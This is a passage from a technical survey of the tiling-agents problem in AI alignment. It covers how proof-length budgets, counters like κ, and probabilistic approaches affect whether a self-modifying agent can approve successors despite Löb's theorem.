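A line of successors needs a new approval at every step, and each agent can act only on an approval that it can read in full. Let N be A1's proof budget, the greatest length of proof that A1 acts on, and let n be A0's. A1's argument has two parts. One is bounded reflection for the limit n, whose shortest proof has R(n) symbols. The other works through A0's code and shows that A0 acts only on proofs of at most n symbols. If this second part takes d symbols, A1 can approve A0 when

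R(n) + d ≤ N.

A0 can then approve a successor with budget n′ when R(n′) + d ≤ n, and each successor can approve the next under the same condition. This condition and the budget arithmetic based on it are inferences from the published bounds on proof length, not published results. The formulas for R(n) below are illustrative, because nobody has worked out the constants.

### Shrinking budgets

Suppose the first agent has a budget of 10^12 symbols, which is a terabyte at one byte per symbol. Suppose also that an agent with a budget below 10^5 symbols, about fifty pages of print, is useless.

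If R(n) = 10n, each successor has a tenth of its parent's budget. The budgets run 10^11, 10^10 and so on down to 10^5, giving seven generations if d is negligible. With d = 10,000, the seventh successor would have about 98,900 symbols, just short of the minimum. If R(n) = n², the first successor has 10^6 symbols and the next would have only 1,000, so the line ends after one generation.

| Reflection cost R(n) | Budgets of useful successors | Generations | First budget needed for seven generations |
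|---|---|---|---|
| 10n | 10^11, 10^10, …, 10^5 | 7 | 10^12 |
| 1,000n | 10^9, 10^6 | 2 | 10^26 |
| n² | 10^6 | 1 | 10^640 |
| 1,000n² | none | 0 | 10^1,021 |

If the proof budget an agent needs grows linearly with its successor's budget, adding a generation multiplies the first agent's budget by a constant. If it grows quadratically, adding a generation doubles the number of digits in the first agent's budget.

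In the unbounded case, an agent with the theory T_10 could approve one with T_9, and each generation lost a reflection axiom. With shrinking budgets, every agent keeps all of T, and starting the line requires no belief in anything beyond T. Shrinking the budget may still be the more serious loss in practice. Going from T_10 to T_9 loses theorems that depend on the tenth layer of reflection, which few everyday goals need. It also loses some short proofs, since a stronger theory can have much shorter proofs of sentences that the weaker one also proves, as *Incompleteness in the finite domain* notes. Going from 10^12 symbols to 10^5 loses every proof longer than 10^5 symbols, whatever its subject. Adding generations is also easier with axioms, because an agent can start at T_1000 instead of T_10 if its designers trust that many layers.

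A successor with a smaller budget can still find proofs faster or more skillfully, because the budget limits only their length. If the first agent never finds a useful proof longer than 10^8 symbols, its successors lose nothing until their budgets fall below that. A designer might want only a line of four or five much better searchers.

### Equal budgets

If R(n) + d ≤ n for even one value of n, an agent with budget n can approve an exact copy of itself. The copy can use the same proof to approve the next copy, so the line never has to end.

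The published bounds don't settle whether one exists. Even the closest pair of bounds on finite consistency, n/(log n)² and c · n for some constant c, leaves a wide gap. With n = 10^12, the lower bound is about 6 × 10^8, ignoring its constant, and the upper bound is c × 10^12, so the budget of 10^12 lies between them unless c is less than 1. The gap is wider for PA, which this pair does not cover.

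A factor of two in proof length can decide whether an agent can approve its copy, though it hardly matters to a logician who wants to know whether the length is polynomial. The answer for the agent may depend on how the theory writes code numbers, whether it allows abbreviations, and whether a proof can reuse an earlier line. Pudlák's survey allows reuse, because rewriting such a proof as a tree, with a fresh copy of a line for each use, may lengthen it exponentially. Duclaux and colleagues use the tree form, so a constant worked out for one measure need not hold for the other.

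PA itself is also limited in what it could prove about equal budgets. Suppose PA could prove that, for every n above some starting value, bounded reflection for the limit n has a proof of at most n − 1 symbols. We need bounded reflection only for sentences of the form "every number passes a given finite check". A single formula can define truth for all such sentences, and bounded reflection for them is itself a sentence of this form.

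PA could then prove that if proofs of at most n − 1 symbols establish only truths, so do proofs of at most n symbols, because bounded reflection for n has a proof of at most n − 1 symbols and is therefore true. Induction from a small limit would extend this to proofs of every length, so PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.

So if R(n) is below n for all large n, PA cannot prove it. This too is an inference. It suggests that tightening Pudlák's construction will not bring R(n) below n for all large n, as long as PA can verify the tightened construction for all n at once. It remains possible to prove that R(n) is below n for one particular n.

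### Growing budgets

One might expect a self-improving agent to give its successor a larger budget than its own. Löb's derivation with lengths counted limits how much larger the budget can be. For a sentence that T cannot prove, it showed that a proof of bounded reflection for n has more than a − s symbols whenever a + e(a) + s ≤ n, where e is the checking cost and s the overhead. Let a be N + s. If n is at least N + e(N + s) + 2s, then R(n) is greater than N, and A1 cannot read the proof it needs. Apart from the overhead, A0's budget must therefore be less than

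N + e(N).

If e(a) = 10a, A0's budget must be less than about eleven times A1's. Over seven generations, the budget could grow by a factor of at most 11^7, or about 19 million. If e(a) = a(log a)² and N = 10^12, the limit for one generation is about 1,600 times A1's budget. If e(a) = a^16, the limit is 10^192 symbols, which is no restriction in practice.

This excludes only larger increases. No known construction allows any increase, and the induction argument for equal budgets applies here too. If PA could prove that bounded reflection for 2n always has a proof of at most n symbols, it could double the trusted limit repeatedly and prove its own consistency.

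### Games that turn on equal budgets

The question of equal budgets also arises for programs that do not build each other. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its budget, that a search with the same budget fails.

They use a program called AntiBot to show that such a proof may not exist. AntiBot plays against a copy of itself and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A successful search would therefore make the proved sentence false, so if the theory proves only truths, the search fails and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot defects" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols, so a program cannot always prove within k symbols what it does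 after a failed search.

One of the nine undecided pairings is DupocBot, which cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is literally the program CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot is a different program, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search of k symbols fails.

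DupocBot has to prove that the theory has no proof that DupocBot and CupodBot are the same program. Proving that they are different is easy but not enough, because a theory with a contradiction proves everything, including that they are the same. DupocBot therefore also has to prove that no proof of about k symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot finds its proof within k symbols, their theory proves Con(k − O(log k)) with a proof of k + O((log k)²) symbols. For k = 10^12, both corrections are tiny compared with k if their constants are moderate.

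In this pairing, they use "hinge" for the statement that DupocBot's proof fits within its budget. Both programs cooperate if the proof fits; otherwise, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates. They list both outcomes because, to their knowledge, it is an open question whether a theory can prove its own consistency up to about k within about k symbols. They assume in their main tables that the proof does not fit, then repeat the analysis assuming that it does.

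A pairing can have more than one hinge. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, there are three possibilities:

- CIMCIC finds its proof, and both cooperate.
- CIMCIC finds no proof, but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, and both defect.
- Neither finds a proof, so CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

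Critch, Dennis and Russell left these three outcomes open in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues have since reduced the problem to two questions about proof length, each at least as hard as the question about consistency.

PrudentBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. Two copies with equal budgets both cooperate if the proofs fit within the budget, and otherwise both defect. In the unbounded version, Barasz and his co-authors had PrudentBot prove the second condition in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues remark that a program with a budget has no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget".

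DupocBot's cooperation with its own copy also depends on what a search finds, but it avoids this problem because the search succeeds. Löb's argument supplies a short enough proof for every large k. To rule out a bad action by its successor, an agent must show that a search fails, so A1 has no such shortcut for proving that A0 will not write 3 and 5 in the registers.

If proving Con(n) turns out to take clearly more than n symbols, agents with equal budgets cannot approve each other by bounded reflection, because bounded reflection for 0 = 1 is Con(n). If it does not, that alone would not let them approve each other, since A1 also needs reflection for sentences about its goal.

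### Starting with a large budget

If the first budget is large enough, the line can have any number of generations the designer chooses in advance. This works for a short line when R(n) is linear. But even if the first agent could store one symbol on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, the line would have only 75 useful generations with R(n) = 10n and four with R(n) = n². Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind an agent that might rewrite itself a thousand times, which would require a first budget of 10^1,005 symbols with R(n) = 10n.

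The proof budget shrinks with each generation, however many successors a parent builds. A parent with a budget of 10^12 symbols can build any number of successors with budgets of 10^11 symbols, and can replace one with another without further loss. This would suit an agent that stays in charge of the programs it builds. It does not help an agent that rewrites itself, because each new version is then the parent of the next, and the budget shrinks with every rewrite.

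### Handing down finished proofs

A1 has to prove bounded reflection anyway, so it could store the result as a lemma. Its successors could then cite the lemma in a few hundred symbols instead of proving it again.

The obvious version of this idea fails. Suppose A0 has a budget of 10^5 symbols, R(n) = 10n, and the lemma is bounded reflection for proofs in T of at most 10^5 symbols. The lemma's proof then has 10^6 symbols. A0 wants to use the lemma to approve a successor with the same budget and the same right to cite it. But if the successor cites the lemma in an argument of 10^5 symbols, the full proof has more than 10^6 symbols, and the lemma does not cover proofs that long. Citing the lemma without counting its proof against the budget has the same effect as adding an axiom, so A0 would need reflection for T with that axiom added.

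A numbered list of lemmas works better. The agents are numbered downwards, so that agent 5 builds agent 4, agent 4 builds agent 3, and so on. They all have the same budget n, and each can cite the lemmas with numbers below its own. Lemma 4 states that if agent 4 proves a statement about its actions and the goal in at most n symbols, that statement is true. To approve agent 4, agent 5 cites lemma 4 and adds the d symbols that describe agent 4. Agent 4 uses lemma 3 to approve agent 3 in the same way.

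All these lemmas are theorems of T, so the first agent can prove them before passing them to its successor. It proves lemma 0 with the partial definition of truth that gives ordinary bounded reflection. It can then treat lemma 0 as another true axiom and prove lemma 1 by the same argument, and so on, so each lemma takes about R(n) symbols. With a first budget of 10^12 symbols and n = 10^5, the agent can prove about a million lemmas if R(n) = 10n and about a hundred if R(n) = n². Without the lemmas, the same budget lasts seven generations in the first case and one in the second.

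PA can prove the whole series of lemmas at once by induction on the lemma's number, with a proof about as long as that of a single lemma. The length of the line then depends on how large a number an agent can write within its budget. For n = 10^5, this allows far more generations than anyone could use.

This scheme is an inference from the construction of short proofs, and it still depends on a first agent that has enough budget for R(n) once. It removes the repeated loss of budget but brings back the countdown from T_10 to T_9, with theorems of T in place of the extra axioms. Agent 5 cannot approve another agent 5 this way because it lacks the lemma it would need. If it tried to prove that lemma, the lower bound would apply to T with lemmas 0 to 4 as axioms. Agent 0 is in the same position as A1 was at the start, and no agent in the line can give its successor a budget larger than n.

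### Adding reflection as an axiom

An agent could skip these proofs and take reflection for T as an axiom. With a budget of a million symbols, it could then approve a successor that reasons in T with a nominal budget of 10^640 symbols, although no physical successor could use that many. But it could not approve a successor that kept the reflection axiom, and the same problem arises with an added consistency axiom.

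Using an axiom that covers itself instead would make the theory inconsistent. Consider the axiom: "T together with this axiom has no proof of a contradiction in at most 1,000,000 symbols." Arithmetic can express this by the same method of self-reference that produces Löb's sentence. The extended theory then proves its own finite consistency in one line, but by the lower bound, a theory that is consistent up to that length has no proof that short. If e(a) = 10a, and the axiom and the overhead together have 1,000 symbols, the length-counted derivation gives a proof of 0 = 1 with about 11,000 symbols. An agent with a budget of 1,000,000 symbols could find that proof, derive 3 · 5 = 12 from it, and write 3 and 5.

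A parent can sometimes approve a successor whose theory is stronger than its own, at least for goals whose failure would have a short disproof. PA can do this for the extension in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* includes a similar unpublished result by Pavel Hrubeš. For any suitable theory S with finitely many axioms and any stronger theory T, there is a true sentence that T does not prove, yet S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S with that sentence added. However, the sentence is self-referential and concerns proofs in S and T, so it would probably not help a successor with its work.

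Such approvals can be chained. Pudlák shows that if theory A has polynomial-length proofs of theory B's finite consistency, and B has them for theory C, then A also has them for C. If C had a short contradiction, B could prove this by calculation. B also has a short proof that C has no such contradiction, so B would be inconsistent, which A's proofs of B's finite consistency rule out.

If every theory could approve itself plus its own consistency axiom in this way, a line of successors could gain any fixed number of such axioms. Pudlák conjectures that the required proofs are too long. For example, if approving a successor whose proofs are limited to n symbols took a proof of 2^√n symbols, a parent limited to 10^12 symbols could approve such a successor only for n up to about 1,600.

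### Writing the proof without a search

A1 can write out a proof of bounded reflection directly, because Pudlák's construction gives a procedure that a program can follow for any given n. At a billion symbols per second, writing a proof of 10^12 symbols takes about 17 minutes, whereas searching for it by trying every string would not finish in any practical amount of time.

So a program may find the proof quickly, but A1's rule still excludes it if it has more than N symbols. A1 cannot make an exception for this proof, because A1's parent approved A1 on the understanding that it would act only on proofs of at most N symbols. If A1's limit had been higher, the parent would have needed a longer proof to approve it.

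Suppose a recipe of this kind let a parent that reasons in a theory S write out, in polynomial time, proofs of finite reflection for its successor's stronger theory T. Suppose also that T proves that every number x has some property that a short certificate can confirm. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* shows that, for each particular x, the parent could then quickly write out a proof in S that x has the property.

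A1 could also accept a program that writes out a proof, with the budget limiting the length of the program instead of the proof. The program for bounded reflection would then be little longer than n written in digits. But for any theorem φ, a program only slightly longer than φ can search through all strings until it reaches a proof of φ. Every theorem that is not too long would therefore fall within the budget, however long its proof. To trust a successor with the same rule, A1 would need reflection for proofs of any length, and Löb's theorem would apply in full.

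A limit on the program's running time avoids this, but a program that runs for t steps writes at most t symbols, so A0 would again act only on proofs of at most t symbols. If A1 has the same time limit, it can use the recipe to approve A0 only if the recipe finishes within t steps. The proof that the recipe writes for the limit t has at least R(t) symbols.

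## Approval rules and tiling designs that use bounds or counters

A limit on proof length is one of several numbers that a design can use in place of full self-trust. Other designs use a count of generations, or of the steps left before something goes wrong, and let agents act on proofs of any length. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two such designs by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can provably justify activating the next, while no agent's deductive power falls below a chosen level.

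### An endless series of theories

When each agent trusted only a weaker theory, the sequence from T_10 down to T_0 had to end. An infinite sequence, in which each theory is PA plus an axiom that the next theory is consistent, seems like an easy way to avoid this.

Löb's theorem rules this out. Let X be the sentence "every theory in the series is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves X. Then PA proves, for each n, that theory n + 1 is inconsistent. But theory n has an axiom that theory n + 1 is consistent, so theory n is inconsistent too. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and since PA proves only truths, every theory in the series is inconsistent.

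The first design avoids this by making the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", where ZFC is the standard set theory. The theory D_n consists of PA and the principle that if ψ(n) holds, then whatever D_{n+1} proves is true. The argument above now fails because it would need ψ(n) for every n. That amounts to the consistency of ZFC, which PA cannot prove.

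But for any particular n, ψ(n) is a finite calculation. An agent that reasons in D_n checks the numbers up to n, finds no contradiction, and so gets reflection for D_{n+1}. It can then use the same inference that A1 wanted to make about A0 to approve a successor that reasons in D_{n+1}. The successor is a copy of its parent with its number raised by one.

The number n counts generations. It limits the search for contradictions in ZFC, but not the proofs that the agents act on. The search takes little compute, since the thousandth agent has to check only a thousand numbers, almost none of which encode a proof. The exhaustive lists for bounded reflection were enormous because they covered every string of up to n symbols.

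If ZFC is consistent, the agents are also right whenever they prove that a detectable event never happens. Suppose D_0 proved that some harmful event never happens, but it does happen. ZFC could then prove, by calculation, both that the event happens and that D_0 proved it never would. ZFC can also prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, then every D_n proves only truths: from some n onwards ψ(n) fails and D_n is just PA, and each earlier theory proves only truths because the next one does. Since D_0 proved a falsehood, ZFC could therefore prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do so only if it is inconsistent.

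### The procrastination paradox

The same guarantee does not hold for goals that require something to happen eventually. Suppose the agents must press a button at some time, and each would rather leave the job to its successor. Agent n looks for a proof in D_n that the button will be pressed at time n + 1 or later. If it finds one, it builds agent n + 1 and does nothing else. Otherwise it presses the button. Assume each agent's search is long enough to include the following argument.

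Agent n can reason that agent n + 1 will either press the button or find a proof in D_{n+1} that a later agent will press it. In the second case, the proved statement is true by reflection. Either way, agent n has proved that a later agent will press the button, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Each agent has a valid proof in its own theory, but the conclusion is false. The theories D_n are therefore consistent but not sound. They even prove that ZFC is inconsistent, since PA can show that all the agents would delay forever if ZFC were consistent. The argument about the button needs only an endless line of agents in which each fully trusts the next, and it does not use ZFC.

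A fixed proof budget changes the outcome but may not improve it much. If T proves only truths, an agent that reasons in T delays only when someone will press the button later. But nobody has ruled out that two agents with equal budgets can approve each other by bounded reflection. If they can, each agent delays for as long as its argument fits within the budget, and the argument's length grows only with the number of digits in the time. With room for 100 binary digits, the agents could wait for about 2^100, or 10^30, steps. This estimate is an inference from the budget condition R(n) + d ≤ n.

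*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a way to avoid independent successors. If the second agent is allowed to think but not act, the first only has to decide whether to accept its judgement about a particular action, which is an easier problem. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change, but the machine would then give up some of the freedom that tiling agents are supposed to have.

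### An unspecified number that falls by one

The second design in the 2013 draft, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds to the language of PA a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number that the theory does not specify. Let T_κ be PA with this symbol and the following axiom for every formula φ(κ), where □ now refers to proofs in T_κ itself:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

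By the axiom of T_κ, anything T_κ proves about κ is also true of κ − 1. This is ordinary reflection except that the number drops by one, which is enough to keep the theory sound. If κ is 0, the axiom has no content, so every theorem of T_κ is true for κ = 0. The axiom is then true for κ = 1, because it requires only that the theorems hold for 0. The theorems are therefore true for κ = 1, and the same step extends this to every later number. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because T_κ does not prove κ > 0 and so never obtains reflection unconditionally.

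The agent's goal has to include κ too. Suppose the goal is "no harm occurs in the next κ steps", and an agent acts only if T_κ proves that its action achieves this. Now suppose A1 is considering whether to build A0, which has the same rule and acts one step later. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, A0 will act only if it has a proof that its action prevents harm for κ steps, and the axiom then implies that the action prevents harm for κ − 1 steps. Building A0 takes one more step, which is harmless, so no harm occurs for κ steps in all. A1 therefore has a proof that building A0 achieves the goal, so it builds A0.

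A0 can approve its own successor by the same proof, with the same κ in the same theory. The number of steps for which a parent can rely on its successor's conclusions falls by one, but one step has passed in the meantime, and no counter in the machine runs down. Since everything T_κ proves holds for every value of κ, an observer who trusts the theory can conclude that no harm ever occurs.

κ limits how far into the future the goal extends, but proofs can have any length. The design also prevents procrastination. An agent that wants to leave the button to its successor can show only that if κ > 0, the button gets pressed. This isn't enough, so the agent presses it. But the agent would refuse to leave the button to a reliable successor for the same reason, so it cannot delegate an open-ended task based only on the successor's future proofs.

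A deadline makes the task manageable if agents press the button whenever they find no proof for doing something else. The goal is then never to let the deadline pass with the button unpressed, which is again a condition on every step.

Another weakness appears when two agents work side by side. If A1 learns that a second agent has just proved an action harmless for κ steps, A1 can conclude only that it is harmless for κ − 1 steps. No time has passed to make up for the missing step, so A1 must check the second agent's proof itself, even though both use the same theory. The number κ makes delegation work along a line of successors, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the agents' surroundings.

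### Winners and losers

Vladimir Slepnev's 2017 post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* poses a simpler version of the problem. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor those accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. X may ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence, so the problem leaves aside the effort of finding proofs.

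A program that accepts no successor wins but is too restrictive. One that accepts only programs with exactly its own code also wins, but it rejects a copy with a trivial change. A program that accepts a program Y if PA proves that Y is a winner runs into the Löbian obstacle and rejects itself.

Slepnev considers a rule that asks for less:

X says yes to chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

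X accepts itself, because "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivially true. But it also accepts every loser. X accepts Y exactly when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". A winner accepts only winners, by definition, so if X accepts Y, this sentence is true. PA can therefore show that the sentence is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The argument assumes nothing about Y, so X accepts Y even if Y always refuses chocolate.

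Once X has accepted a loser, X is a loser too, so the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is true because its first half is false. DIMCID defected against everyone for a similar reason.

### The naive rule with a proof budget

Now replace the oracle with a search limited to k symbols, and call the program X_k. It accepts Y if T has a proof of at most k symbols that if X_k is a winner, then Y is a winner. Let p(k) be this sentence for some fixed loser Y. From the code of X_k and the definition of a winner, T can prove for all k at once:

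□_k p(k) → p(k).

This is the premise of the bounded Löb theorem. By the machine-checked version for f(k) = k, p(k) has a proof within the budget for every k above some threshold, and X_k accepts the loser. The naive rule therefore still fails with a large enough proof budget. This is an inference from the theorem, since the post deals only with the oracle.

The failure is less complete than in the unbounded case. A sentence about Y contains Y's code, so X_k cannot accept any program whose code is longer than k symbols. The threshold also depends on Y. A program that always refuses chocolate can be very short, so the simplest losing programs may be among the first that X_k accepts.

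The naive rule may even work at some budgets. If "X_k is a winner" takes 10,000 symbols to write out, X_k needs only some tens of thousands of symbols to prove that if X_k is a winner, then X_k is a winner. Löb's argument requires a much larger budget. In the earlier illustration of the threshold, it applied only above 10^7 symbols if confirming a proof takes ten times its length. Between these figures, X_k might accept its own copy and no losers, unless some loser has a shorter proof that does not follow Löb's argument. A designer could hardly rely on this, because increasing the program's budget would at some point turn it from a winner into a loser.

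### Counting the steps to a loss

Slepnev repairs the rule by counting how soon a program can lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The new rule is:

X says yes to chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't lose in n steps.

X still accepts itself, by the same trivial proof. It also accepts modified versions of itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. If PA proves only truths, we can show that X wins by induction on the number of steps. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step, and neither can any program it accepts. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so the successors it accepts can't either, and so on for any number of steps.

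The Löbian proof that ruined the naive rule no longer works. The definition of losing implies only that if X accepts Y and X can't lose in n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose in n steps. The rule requires Y to be safe for as many steps as X, so the definition falls one step short and never gives PA the reflection that Löb's theorem requires. For a Y that refuses chocolate, the rule's condition fails at n = 1, and PA could prove the condition only if PA were inconsistent.

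One commenter took the steps to be steps of computation and proposed a successor that runs X to the end and then refuses chocolate. This successor always takes longer than X but still loses. Slepnev replied that n counts programs in the line of successors. So n, like κ, does not measure proof length or running time. The two designs also work in much the same way, with a guarantee for n steps that shrinks by one step at each handover, though Slepnev was unsure how his rule relates to parametric polymorphism.

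When proof length is limited, the repaired rule has an advantage over bounded reflection because it lets a copy have the same proof budget as its parent. The proof that X_k is at least as safe as X_k is only a few times as long as the statement, however long the proofs for reflection are.

Approving a copy with a larger budget k′ is harder. X_{k′} would accept a program that refuses chocolate only if T had a contradiction of about k′ symbols. To approve X_{k′}, X_k has to prove, among other things, that if T has no contradiction of up to about k symbols, it has none of up to about k′ symbols. If k′ is far larger than k, the lower bounds for finite consistency statements make this proof long too. The repaired rule removes the need for a long proof when an agent approves an equal, but not when it approves a successor with a much larger budget. These points about budgets are also inferences.

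The post also gives a rule, proposed by Wei, that doesn't use a number. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. Every program in the chain of successors is then one that X would accept, so it says yes to chocolate. But the rule excludes any successor that would use better judgement to accept a program X rejects. Slepnev found a program that his own rule accepts and Wei's does not.

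In all these rules, X compares Y with X itself and never proves that either will win. This is enough for the chocolate model because X says yes to chocolate by construction. An agent in the world has to work out which actions serve its goal, and the comparison helps only if the agent already does this properly. Slepnev left open how far the idea generalises.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor returned to the chocolate model in 2025. In *Working through a small tiling result*, he locates the difficulty in asking one proof of fixed length to vouch for future proofs of every length. His remedy is to prove only that whenever a successor comes along, there will be a proof, of some length, that it is safe. He defines "good" as follows:

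X is good ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □(Y is good).

The definition is unusual because the box requires X to accept only programs that have a proof of goodness, whether or not they are good. Suppose X takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □(Y is good). Proving that X is good then only requires showing that □(Y is good) implies □(Y is good). This is trivial, so X accepts itself.

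A commenter objected that a self-referential definition like this might have many solutions, in which case an agent would trust its exact copy but not a variant that used another solution. He withdrew the objection when he noticed that all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

Payor's rule contains no bound or counter. Under it, X can prove that there is a proof that its successors will take the chocolate, but it can't conclude that they will. Only someone who already trusts the theory can take that step, which removes the box. Payor calls the method brittle. X rejects a harmless program that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because this adds a second box. He says bounded trust would help here, and bounded reflection would remove a box from proofs of limited length, with the usual drawback.

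### Searching ever longer proofs

Payor has also sketched how a program could use a growing limit, although his sketch is about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and not about successors. The program searches short proofs first and longer ones later. If it takes longer to find a proof, others will find it correspondingly harder to reason about. Let A_k(B) mean that program A with maximum limit k cooperates with program B. Payor's rule is:

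A_k(B) ↔ for some i ≤ k, □_i(□_{i+C} A_k(B) → B(A_k)).

At stage i, program A looks for a proof of at most i symbols that if A's cooperation has a proof of at most i + C symbols, then B cooperates, where C is a constant. If A finds one, it cooperates. Payor claims that two such programs cooperate if both limits are large enough and that both defect otherwise, but gives no full proof.

The constant C is a problem if length means the number of symbols. Once A has found a proof of i symbols, a proof that A cooperates has to check A's proof, which takes e(i) symbols. If e(i) is 10i, no fixed C is large enough for large i, and i + C would have to become something like 10i + C. This correction is an inference from the number of symbols that checking takes, and it might leave the rest of the idea intact.

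A related result, Payor's lemma, says that if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. Its proof is shorter than that of Löb's theorem:

1. T ⊢ x → (□x → x), because an implication holds whenever its second half does.
2. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distribution.
3. T ⊢ □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. T ⊢ □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 3.
5. T ⊢ x, from line 4 and the assumption.

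Payor's proof needs no self-referential sentence and never uses the checking rule □A → □□A. In Löb's derivation, that rule put the term e(a) inside a box, where it took up most of the length limit. In Payor's proof, T has to confirm only the very short proof of line 1 and the proof of line 3. The outer box therefore needs room for the proof of line 3 and for slightly more than the inner box allows. A bounded version of the lemma should have simpler length conditions than the bounded Löb theorem, though the versions in circulation are still rough and lack exact figures. Such a lemma would help programs that cooperate, but it doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to trust its successor's proofs.

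### Yudkowsky's case for solving the unbounded problem first

None of these designs relies on real agents being bounded, which fits the chess analogy behind the 2013 draft. When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he wrote that "In real life we're always bounded" is "no excuse" for leaving the unbounded problem unsolved, though he added that nobody can be certain the analogy holds for real self-modifying AI.

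He also regarded boundedness as a separate source of trouble, to which the draft gives a chapter without even a partial solution. The trouble concerns what an agent should try to prove, and he lists three criteria that do not work:

- Maximizing means choosing the best available action. A bounded agent can't examine all its options, so it can't show that any of them is the best.
- Satisficing means accepting any action that is good enough. Yudkowsky calls this too weak. If an agent requires a 90 percent chance of success, it may approve a successor that achieves just 90 percent when it could easily have built one that achieves 99.
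- Swapping is the criterion of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, under which an agent replaces its program when it can prove that the replacement is better than carrying on. Yudkowsky calls it underspecified. It leaves open which of many improvements to adopt, for instance, and carrying on includes the chance of finding a better one tomorrow.

A shorter reflection proof would solve none of these problems. If T had a proof of bounded reflection that fitted easily within A1's budget, A1 could trust A0's proofs about the goal, but A1's designers would still have to decide what the goal should require of an agent that can't consider everything. However, the argument that boundedness is no excuse does not show that bounds are useless. Chess has a trivial unbounded solution and a hard bounded one, whereas Löb's theorem forbids the unbounded form of self-trust but each bounded instance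 has a proof.

### Trust without proof

The opposing view is that the Löbian approach is unnecessary, because an agent that reasons with probabilities does not need to prove that its successor is right. Abram Demski has said that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks expected value describes agents better, and he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have the system prove a safety condition for each of its actions.

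Bounds can still appear in this setting as limits on risk. A commenter on Payor's post suggested accepting a successor if its chance of failure is provably below some limit, and lowering that limit with each generation. If the limit is 1 in 2,000 for the first successor and halves each time, the total risk over an endless line of successors is at most 1 in 1,000. Payor replied that one needs some reason to trust the probabilities.

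Yudkowsky's reservation was different: probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. New evidence can lower a probability, but it cannot invalidate a valid proof. His design for logical agents, in which one component suggests actions and another verifies them, therefore does not carry over to agents that maximise expected utility. A simple verifier can safely accept a proof from a clever but unreliable source, but if the source supplies evidence instead, it may have left out whatever counts against its proposal.

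Demski and colleagues went beyond Armstrong's observation by giving positive tiling results. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates their main theorem, which concerns agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent evaluates a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, by the probabilities it started with. Let u be its utility, o an observation, and m an action that modifies the agent. The theorem states that

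E(u | π(o) = m) ≤ the greatest value of E(u | π(o) = a) among actions a that modify nothing.

The agent thus never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent's initial probabilities are coherent and that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows the truth of every mathematical claim. It also assumes that:

- a modification fixes what the agent does in one other situation;
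- the outcome depends on what the agent does, and not on whether a modification made it do so (fairness);
- the agent expects to do at least as well by choosing its actions in both situations as it would with any fixed pair of actions (faith in joint argmax);
- the choice that is best for the pair agrees with the choice the agent would make in the other situation alone;
- the agent knows that it chooses in this way.

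In the proof, fairness implies that a modification is worth the same as some ordinary action now together with a fixed action in the other situation. The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second action to its own later choice. Since it knows how it will choose, it can get this value with an ordinary action now, so the modification gains it nothing.

Omniscience is a severe assumption here. The agent builds a successor it cannot fully predict because its own reasoning is limited. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that the assumption also leads to contradictions when an agent's environment can contain a description of the agent, as it can when an agent considers modifying itself. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the tension is in the proof itself, which requires the agent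 to know the value of its later choice but not which action it will choose.

That work replaces omniscience with learning over many rounds. It builds on the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which face decision problems repeatedly and need not know all mathematical truths. The resulting agent's preference for modifying itself tends to zero on average if its situations have a suitable structure, or if it commits itself to trying every relevant combination of ordinary actions again and again.

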